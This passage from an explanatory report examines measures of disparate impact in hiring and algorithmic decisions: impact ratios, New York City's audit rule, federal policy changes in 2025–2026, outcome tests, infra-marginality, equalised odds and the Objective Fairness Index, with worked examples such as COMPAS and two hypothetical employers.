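Raghavan and Kim are more concerned about developers building a model to pass the test. In a lawsuit, the test applies to real applicants and decisions the employer has already made, but a developer who tests a model before releasing it can choose the data. Suppose a model accepts 50 of 100 men and 35 of 100 women in a test set, for an impact ratio of 0.70. The developer adds 50 well-qualified women, and the model accepts 40 of them. It has now accepted 75 of 150 women, so the ratio rises to 1 even though the model hasn't changed. Scarone and colleagues add similar records to repair training data, where the aim is to change the model.

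Developers can also avoid a statistically significant result by using a smaller test set. Even without this manipulation, a result may not hold in another city or year, because different people will apply. Some tools don't have a clear set of applicants. If a program searches a website's profiles and recommends ten people to a recruiter, the selection rate depends on whether one counts everyone on the site, everyone in the same industry, or only those with suitable qualifications.

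Comparing selection rates also doesn't show whether the predictions are accurate. A model that selects people at random will have nearly equal rates across groups in a large enough sample. Raghavan and Kim therefore suggest that audits before release add measures based on the outcomes recorded in the training data, such as whether a given score predicts the same job performance in every group. These measures can fail when the records are biased, for instance if managers gave one group unfairly poor reviews. Selection rates don't depend on those reviews, so Raghavan and Kim would keep them as one check among several.

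### New York City's audit ratio

New York City's law on automated hiring tools requires employers to publish impact ratios but sets no minimum value. Like the federal guidelines, it compares each category with the one that has the highest selection rate. The city's ratio doesn't include the guidelines' allowance for small samples, which makes it risky to use that category as the benchmark.

If everyone has an even chance of scoring above the median, the probability that at least three people in a category of four do so is 5/16, or 31 percent. When that happens, the category's scoring rate is at least 75 percent, and a much larger category with a rate of 50 percent gets a ratio of 0.67 or less. The city lets auditors leave out a category with less than 2 percent of the data, but in an audit of 200 people they must include a category of four, because it makes up exactly 2 percent.

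For tools that produce scores, the audit calculates the ratio from scoring rates, the share of each category that scores above the median. It therefore in effect uses a cut-off that about half of all people pass, whatever cut-off the employer uses. If two equally large groups have average scores half a standard deviation apart, about 60 percent of one group and 40 percent of the other score above the median, a ratio of 0.67. The actual impact ratio could be anything from the earlier 0.37, if the employer interviews a tenth of the unprotected group, to 0.87, if it interviews nine tenths.

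A fixed cut-off makes tools easier to compare, since an employer can't improve the published figure by selecting more people. But the figure doesn't show how the tool affects applicants at a particular company. Anyone comparing published audits, as Gerchick and colleagues did, has to check whether each ratio describes selections or scores.

### Where the federal rules stand in late 2026

OFCCP removed the 2020 rule's evidence requirements in a final rule that took effect on September 5, 2023, as Szarenski reported in *OFCCP Releases Final PDN Rule* (2023). In January 2025, President Trump revoked Executive Order 11246, the basis for the agency's reviews of race and sex discrimination by contractors. An April 2025 order, *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy*, made enforcing disparate-impact liability a low priority for federal agencies.

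The Justice Department went further on June 9, 2026, when its Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch, concluded that the EEOC's disparate-impact guidelines are unconstitutional. According to Knappenberger (2026), in the Courthouse News Service article *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional*, the office objected that the guidelines allow liability for unequal effects alone and push employers towards decisions based on race. In its view, the law covers only practices that reflect a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination.

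The opinion would make cases harder to win whichever disparity measure the plaintiff used. Employers would only have to show that a practice is rational or helpful for a valid business purpose, and aptitude tests would count as job-related unless proved otherwise. Plaintiffs would have to show that the practice itself caused the disparity, and that an alternative would serve the employer equally well. A group of former agency leaders disputes the opinion. According to the law firm Husch Blackwell, they argue that the Supreme Court has long treated the bans on intentional discrimination and on disparate impact as compatible. They also criticise the opinion for relying on a concurrence by Justice Scalia that no other justice joined.

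The EEOC is moving to drop the Uniform Guidelines. It planned to issue a final rule in November 2026 and stop using the guidelines in January 2027, according to the National Law Review's *The EEOC’s Regulatory Agenda* (2026). Law360 reported that the proposed rescission has since gone to the White House for review. The EEOC has stated that its action would not affect how other agencies interpret and apply the guidelines, so the four-fifths rule would remain in parts of federal practice.

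Title VII also remains in force. Congress wrote the disparate-impact framework into the statute in 1991, and private plaintiffs and state agencies can still bring cases under it. The National Law Review points out that withdrawing the guidelines would remove the accepted method for validating a test but not the employer's liability if the test has an adverse impact. Courts may continue to use the guidelines' validation principles. The statute sets no numerical threshold for disparate impact, so judges must still choose between measures case by case.

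Less data may be available for calculating these measures. In July, the EEOC (2026) proposed to end the reports in which large employers list their workers by race and sex. On December 8, it voted two to one to end the annual collection from large companies, according to NPR's *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race* (2026). These reports count employees by job category but don't count applicants, so they were never enough on their own to calculate a selection rate. A separate EEOC plan matters more for impact ratios because it would end the guidelines' requirement that employers keep the records needed to analyse their selection procedures by race, sex and ethnicity. Without those records, a plaintiff may be unable to fill in the two-by-two table used to calculate all of these measures.

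## Whether a different value means different discrimination

Courts and auditors use disparity measures to look for discrimination, so a measure that gives two datasets different values helps them only if the datasets differ in discrimination. In the harsher constructed series, the two favourable rates never change, but Uniform Bias is 1.5 percent when 995 of the 1,000 people are protected and 75 percent when only five are. Scarone and colleagues interpret the low value as barely any discrimination and the high value as strong discrimination.

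### A disadvantaged majority

When nearly everyone is protected, Uniform Bias is low because it compares the group mostly with itself.

This makes sense if the number of places is fixed. In the dataset with 995 protected people, 203 people can have the favourable outcome. If the decision-maker stopped favouring the other five, everyone would have the same chance, and a protected person's would rise from 20 to 20.3 percent. In the dataset with five protected people, it would rise from 20 to 79.7 percent. Uniform Bias is the share of this equal chance that a protected person loses through unequal treatment. They lose very little of it in the first dataset but most of it in the second.

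But in both datasets, a protected person's chance is only a quarter of an unprotected person's. An employer might run a training scheme with unlimited places in two towns, accepting 20 percent of protected applicants and 80 percent of unprotected applicants in each. Nearly all applicants are protected in one town, and hardly any are in the other. The employer's policy is the same in both towns, and a protected applicant has the same complaint, but Uniform Bias is 1.5 percent in the first and 75 percent in the second.

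Having a fixed number of places weakens this objection but doesn't remove it. Someone who fails to get one of 203 jobs can still complain that their chance would have been four times as high if they had belonged to the other group, even if ending the favouritism would hardly have helped them.

Scarone and colleagues' definition of an unbiased dataset avoids this problem because it requires every group to have the overall rate. For the five unprotected people, Uniform Bias is 1 − 0.80/0.203, or −2.94, meaning that they have almost four times as many favourable outcomes as at parity. If both groups must meet the 10 percent standard, the protected rate must be at least 0.9 times the overall rate and the unprotected rate at most 1.1 times the overall rate, so the impact ratio must be at least 0.9/1.1, or 0.82. Every row in both constructed series has a lower ratio and therefore fails. Some rows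 looked acceptable only because the tables gave the protected group's value alone.

### Three parity targets for Adult

There is more than one way to equalise the rates of women and men in the Adult income data.

| | High-earning women | High-earning men | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual numbers | 1,179 | 6,662 | 7,841 |
| Parity with the total fixed | 2,594 | 5,247 | 7,841 |
| Women raised to the men's rate | 3,293 | 6,662 | 9,955 |
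| Men lowered to the women's rate | 1,179 | 2,385 | 3,564 |

Scarone and colleagues use all three targets. They introduce the example by raising the women or lowering the men, then calculate Uniform Bias with the total fixed. (They print 3,296 women and 2,375 men, because they round the two rates to 30.6 and 10.9 percent before multiplying.)

The Uniform Bias of 55 percent is the women's shortfall when the total number of high earners is fixed. If the target is the men's rate, women are short by 2,114 high earners, or 64 percent, which is 1 minus the impact ratio. If the men's rate should instead fall to the women's, women have no shortfall, and 4,277 too many men have high incomes.

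No rule limits how many people can earn more than $50,000, so the men's rate seems the more natural target for incomes. A bank with a fixed lending budget might prefer to hold the total constant, but the bank in Scarone and colleagues' example has no such limit, since it plans to lend to everyone above the income line. The choice matters little for Adult, where the shortfall is large either way, at 55 or 64 percent. It matters much more in the dataset with 995 protected people, where the shortfall is either 1.5 or 75 percent.

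### Two employers with the same table

Even if everyone agreed on a benchmark, equal values wouldn't necessarily mean equal discrimination. In the COMPAS data, white people and women each get roughly 30 percent fewer high risk scores than they would at parity. Scarone and colleagues report a consensus that the racial gap is discrimination but leave open whether the gap between women and men is, a distinction that nothing in the two values supports.

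Two hypothetical employers each have 500 protected and 500 unprotected applicants. Employer A hires every qualified applicant and nobody else. Employer B also hires only qualified applicants, but rejects one in five of the qualified protected applicants because of their group.

| | Employer A | Employer B |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified protected applicants | 200 (40%) | 250 (50%) |
| Qualified unprotected applicants | 250 (50%) | 250 (50%) |
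| Protected applicants hired | 200 | 200 |
| Unprotected applicants hired | 250 | 250 |
| Qualified protected applicants rejected | 0 | 50 |

Both employers hire 40 percent of one group and 50 percent of the other, so every measure calculated only from group membership and hiring has the same value for both.

An employer can discriminate in the same way and still hire both groups at equal rates. If half of the protected applicants and 40 percent of the unprotected applicants were qualified, an employer that rejected every unqualified applicant and one in five qualified protected applicants would hire 40 percent of each group. Its impact ratio would be 1, which indicates no disparity.

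In *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination*, Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2016) call this the "qualified pool" problem, because the share of qualified people in each group is unknown.

### Comparing similar applicants

The most direct solution is to record who is qualified and compare only those people. Among qualified applicants, Employer A hires everyone in both groups, while Employer B hires 80 percent of one group and everyone in the other. The conditional measures in Žliobaitė's survey apply the same approach to other legitimate factors.

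*A causal framework for discovering and removing direct and indirect discrimination* (2016) uses a diagram of causes to separate the ways group membership may affect a decision. The effect may be direct, or it may pass through an unjustified intermediate factor, such as a neighbourhood, or a justified one. In the paper's model, the mean difference is the total of these effects. The method estimates the effect along each route separately and treats it as discrimination if it exceeds a threshold that the user sets according to the law.

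Somebody still has to decide which factors are legitimate. In 1955, the Duke Power Company began to require a high-school diploma for promotion, which excluded most of its Black employees. Comparing only employees with diplomas would have hidden the effect of this rule. But in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the Supreme Court found that the diploma had little to do with job performance and held the requirement illegal. Corbett-Davies and Goel point out in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) that the same gap would have been legal if the diploma had been necessary for the work.

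They give a similar warning about redlining, the illegal practice of denying loans by neighbourhood. A bank could estimate risk from an applicant's neighbourhood alone and ignore income and credit history. It would treat all applicants within each neighbourhood alike, yet reject creditworthy people from minority groups who live in high-risk areas.

Leaving out a legitimate factor causes the opposite error. A lender may know things about applicants that an analyst doesn't, and these may explain a gap that remains after adjustment. *Bias at the Borderline* (2026), an audit of peer review, makes this point about papers with equal review scores. The people who decide on acceptance also read the full reviews and authors' rebuttals, so unequal acceptance rates at the same score don't establish that they hold one group to a higher standard.

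### Looking at how decisions turn out

The economist Gary Becker proposed a test that doesn't need a full record of qualifications. It compares how often each group's borrowers repay, rather than how often a bank lends to each group. If borrowers from the protected group repay more often, the bank may be lending only to exceptionally good applicants from that group.

This outcome test would not expose Employer B. The test can detect a higher standard, but Employer B rejects qualified people at random. If all qualified people succeed in the job, then everyone it hires succeeds, in both groups, and the 50 people it wrongly rejected have no job performance to measure.

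The test can also indicate discrimination where there is none, because a group's success rate is an average over everyone selected, including people far above the cut-off. Simoiu and colleagues imagine police officers who search any driver with at least a 10 percent chance of carrying contraband. White drivers have either a 1 or 75 percent chance, and Black drivers have either a 1 or 50 percent chance. The officers use the same threshold for everyone, but 75 percent of their searches of white drivers succeed and only 50 percent of their searches of Black drivers do. The outcome test would wrongly indicate that they search Black drivers on weaker evidence. This problem is called infra-marginality because the averages don't describe the people at the margin, where a decision could have gone either way.

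Gaebler and Goel (2024), in *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination*, combine the outcome test with a comparison of decision rates. They infer discrimination against a group only if its applicants get loans less often and its borrowers repay more often. In one of their examples, a bank lends to anyone with at least an even chance of repaying, and 71 percent of borrowers in one group repay, compared with 64 percent in the other. The outcome test alone would wrongly suggest that the bank holds the group with the higher repayment rate to a stricter standard. But applicants in that group also get loans more often, so the combined test doesn't indicate discrimination.

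The combined test is reliable if one group's share of the applicants rises or falls steadily as the probability of repayment rises. (The same property guarantees Scanlan's pattern in the latent-score model.) To see why the test is reliable in this case, suppose the bank does not hold the protected group to a higher threshold. If that group's applicants are better risks overall, the group will get loans at least as often as the other group. If they are worse risks, its borrowers will repay no more often than the others. Either way, at least one of the two signs of discrimination is missing.

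Gaebler and Goel checked this condition using estimated risks in lending, law school admissions, criminal justice and police searches, and found that it held approximately in all four. The check was indirect, because they observed repayment only among people who had received loans, and they didn't have all the information the decision-makers had. They then applied the test to 2.8 million police stops by 56 agencies in California and found widespread discrimination in searches of Black and Hispanic people.

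If the condition fails, two situations with opposite discrimination can produce the same rates. Simoiu and colleagues construct an example with two groups of drivers, red and blue:

| | Red drivers | Blue drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Share searched | 71% | 64% |
| Searches that find contraband | 39% | 44% |
| Threshold if officers discriminate against red drivers | 30% | 35% |
| Threshold if officers discriminate against blue drivers | 30% | 25% |

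Both pairs of thresholds are consistent with the search and success rates in the table. In the pair where blue drivers face the lower threshold, their risks are also more spread out, so officers can more easily tell who is likely to be carrying contraband. Officers then search fewer blue drivers and succeed more often, even though they require less evidence. So even with outcomes added, the table doesn't show which group is discriminated against.

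To separate such cases, Simoiu and colleagues use a statistical model to estimate the thresholds and the spread of risks jointly, and they applied it to 4.5 million traffic stops in North Carolina. *Mitigating Included- and Omitted-Variable Bias in Estimates of Disparate Impact* (2018) cites this analysis as evidence that infra-marginality probably made the outcome test misleading on real data. Gaebler and Goel object that the results are sensitive to the exact form of the model, because the data alone don't determine them.

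### Error rates and unequal qualification rates

A qualification column can also be used to compare mistakes. Equalised odds requires that qualified people have the same chance of acceptance in each group, and that unqualified people in one group have the same chance as unqualified people in another. Employer A meets this standard and Employer B doesn't.

Equalised odds generally conflicts with equal selection rates, also known as statistical parity. Let q_p and q_u be the two groups' qualification rates, and suppose a classifier accepts a fraction t of the qualified people and a fraction e of the unqualified people in both groups. A group's favourable rate is then q·t + (1 − q)·e, and the gap between the groups is

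f_u − f_p = (q_u − q_p) × (t − e)

This is zero only if the qualification rates are equal or the classifier is no better than a lottery (t = e). *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds*, published in January 2026, derives this result and illustrates it with a bank that has mortgage applications from 6,000 experienced workers and 2,000 young workers. A third of the experienced workers and a tenth of the young workers would repay on time. The table gives four ways of accepting applicants, with experienced workers first in each pair.

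| | Repayers accepted | Non-repayers accepted | All applicants accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30%, 30% | 30%, 30% | 30%, 30% |
| B | 70%, 70% | 30%, 30% | 43%, 34% |
| C | 70%, 70% | 10%, 26% | 30%, 30% |
| D | 45%, 80% | 30%, 30% | 35%, 35% |

Option A meets both standards but selects people at random. Option B meets equalised odds, but its impact ratio is 0.78, just below the four-fifths threshold. A perfect classifier would have a ratio of only 0.3, because it would accept exactly the people who repay. Among classifiers that meet equalised odds, a more accurate one therefore has a larger mean difference. Options C and D equalise selection rates by treating either non-repayers or repayers differently across groups.

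The paper recommends checking for unequal qualification rates before relying on statistical parity. It points out that a Dutch framework for assessing risk profiling recommends testing whether the people selected mirror the population, which is mathematically the same as statistical parity, and that this recommendation doesn't mention error rates.

But unequal error rates aren't proof of discrimination either. *Fairness in machine learning* (Long, 2020) gives the example of a teacher who marks two sections of a course with the same rubric. Section 1 has 20 papers that deserve an A and 10 that deserve a B, and Section 2 has the reverse. The teacher gives 10 Bs in Section 1, two of them wrongly, and 20 in Section 2, four of them wrongly, so 80 percent of the Bs in each section are deserved. But 10 percent of the papers that deserve an A get a B in Section 1, compared with 40 percent in Section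 2.

Long argues that a wronged student in Section 2 can complain about the mistake but not about unfairness to the section. If the teacher ignores which section a paper comes from, the same paper gets the same grade in either section. The error rates can differ only because more of the A papers in Section 2 looked like B papers.

COMPAS shows a similar pattern. Among people who were not rearrested, it had rated 44.9 percent of Black defendants and 23.5 percent of white defendants as higher risk. Yet a given score meant about the same chance of rearrest for both groups. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017) proves that if two groups reoffend at different rates, a tool whose high-risk label is equally accurate for both can't also have equal error rates for both. In the data Long uses, 51 percent of Black defendants and 39 percent of white defendants were rearrested.

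Corbett-Davies and Goel likewise expect unequal error rates whenever the groups' true risks differ. Equalizing the rates may require labelling some low-risk people in one group as high-risk. Error rates clearly distinguish Employer A from Employer B because everyone in that example is plainly qualified or unqualified and Employer A never makes a mistake.

### The Objective Fairness Index

Briscoe and Gebremedhin (2024), in *Facets of Disparate Impact*, combine selection rates and qualifications in a single number. For each group, they take the favourable outcomes given to unqualified people, subtract the favourable outcomes withheld from qualified people, and divide by the size of the group. The Objective Fairness Index is one group's result minus the other's. In the notation used here, this simplifies to

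index = (f_p − f_u) − (q_p − q_u)

so it subtracts the gap in qualifications from the gap in selection. It is 0 for Employer A and −0.1 for Employer B.

Briscoe and Gebremedhin designed the index to fit *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), in which the Supreme Court ruled against New Haven for discarding a promotion test because of its unequal results. In their simplified version, 1 of 6 candidates in one group and 7 of 18 in the other are qualified. The test promotes all the qualified candidates and one unqualified candidate from the larger group. The impact ratio is 0.38, but the index is −0.06. If the city discards the test and promotes nobody, the selection rates are equal, but the index rises to 0.22 because more of the larger group's candidates lose promotions they deserved.

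The index can miss discrimination because wrongly rejecting qualified people and wrongly accepting unqualified people cancel out. If Employer B accepted 50 unqualified protected people in place of the 50 qualified ones it rejected, the index would be 0, although the employer would still be rejecting one in five qualified protected applicants. The suggested limit is also loose, since both Employer B and the discarded test fall within it. Briscoe and Gebremedhin derive this upper bound of 0.3 in either direction from the spread of the index across all possible tables of predictions and outcomes, and advise a stricter limit when better predictions are likely.

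Briscoe and Gebremedhin find that a naive Bayes classifier, trained on census data from Georgia to predict employment, favours Pacific Islanders in seven of eight comparisons by the impact ratio but in only two by the index. By both measures, COMPAS disadvantages some racial groups. Long's reported rates imply an index value of about −0.12 for Black defendants compared with white defendants. Briscoe and Gebremedhin conclude that the algorithm is biased even if the recorded outcomes are correct.

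This conclusion doesn't follow, because the index is also affected by infra-marginality. Suppose that everyone in one group had a 51 percent chance of rearrest and everyone in another had a 39 percent chance, and that a tool estimated these chances accurately and labelled anyone above 50 percent as high-risk. It would label everyone in the first group and nobody in the second. The index would be −0.88, although the tool applied the same threshold to both groups.

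### When the records reflect discrimination

All these methods depend on records of who was qualified, creditworthy or likely to reoffend. Employer B's managers may have marked the 50 people they turned away as unqualified. Employer B's records would then show 200 qualified protected applicants, all hired, exactly like Employer A's. Conditional measures, error rates and the Objective Fairness Index would show no sign of discrimination by either employer.

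Corbett-Davies and Goel call this kind of error in the recorded outcome "label bias". Black people who commit a minor offence, such as drug use, are often more likely to be arrested than white people who commit the same offence, so a model that predicts arrests may overstate the risk that Black people pose. They suggest predicting arrests for violent crime, which researchers believe are less affected by this bias, but acknowledge that there is no easy solution.

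*Machine Learning Fairness Notions* (Makhlouf, Zhioua and Palamidessi, 2020) describes an admissions system at St George's medical school that learned from the staff's earlier decisions. The staff had rejected applications with language mistakes, which were more common among non-native speakers, and the system came to associate birthplace and address with rejection. It kept making this association after non-native applicants' English had improved. An analyst who measured merit by the staff's decisions would have counted many of the system's rejections as correct.

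Makhlouf and colleagues therefore base the choice of measure partly on whether there is a reliable record of the right outcome, which selection rates don't need. *A Review of Fairness and a Practical Guide* (Barr, Erdelyi and colleagues, 2024) includes a flowchart with twelve criteria, one of which is bias in the data. Barr, Erdelyi and colleagues also warn that an unwanted bias in a system doesn't always lead to an unfair outcome.

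Accurate records may still reflect earlier discrimination, as in the National Research Council's example of housing and schooling. *Recent Contributions to Theories of Discrimination* (2022) summarises how the economists Bohren, Hull and Imas distinguish direct discrimination by a decision-maker from systemic discrimination, which comes from earlier stages of life or other institutions. A hiring process may therefore be discriminatory even if the recruiter treats equally rated men and women alike.

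*Treatment effects without multicollinearity?* (2024) estimates that discrimination costs Black people in its data a total of $3,740 a year in earnings, of which $2,230 is due to direct discrimination. A measure that treated every difference in background as a legitimate explanation would leave out the remaining $1,510.

Based on the same distinction, Briscoe and Gebremedhin see a case for social programmes instead of changes to the employer's test when selection rates differ but the index is near zero. By that reasoning, Employer A would have nothing to correct, whatever the history behind its applicants' qualifications.

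Experts can build such judgements into Scarone and colleagues' method by adjusting its targets. If they accept the gap between women and men in COMPAS and want to remove only the racial gaps within each sex, the method adds 8,705 records instead of 11,621.
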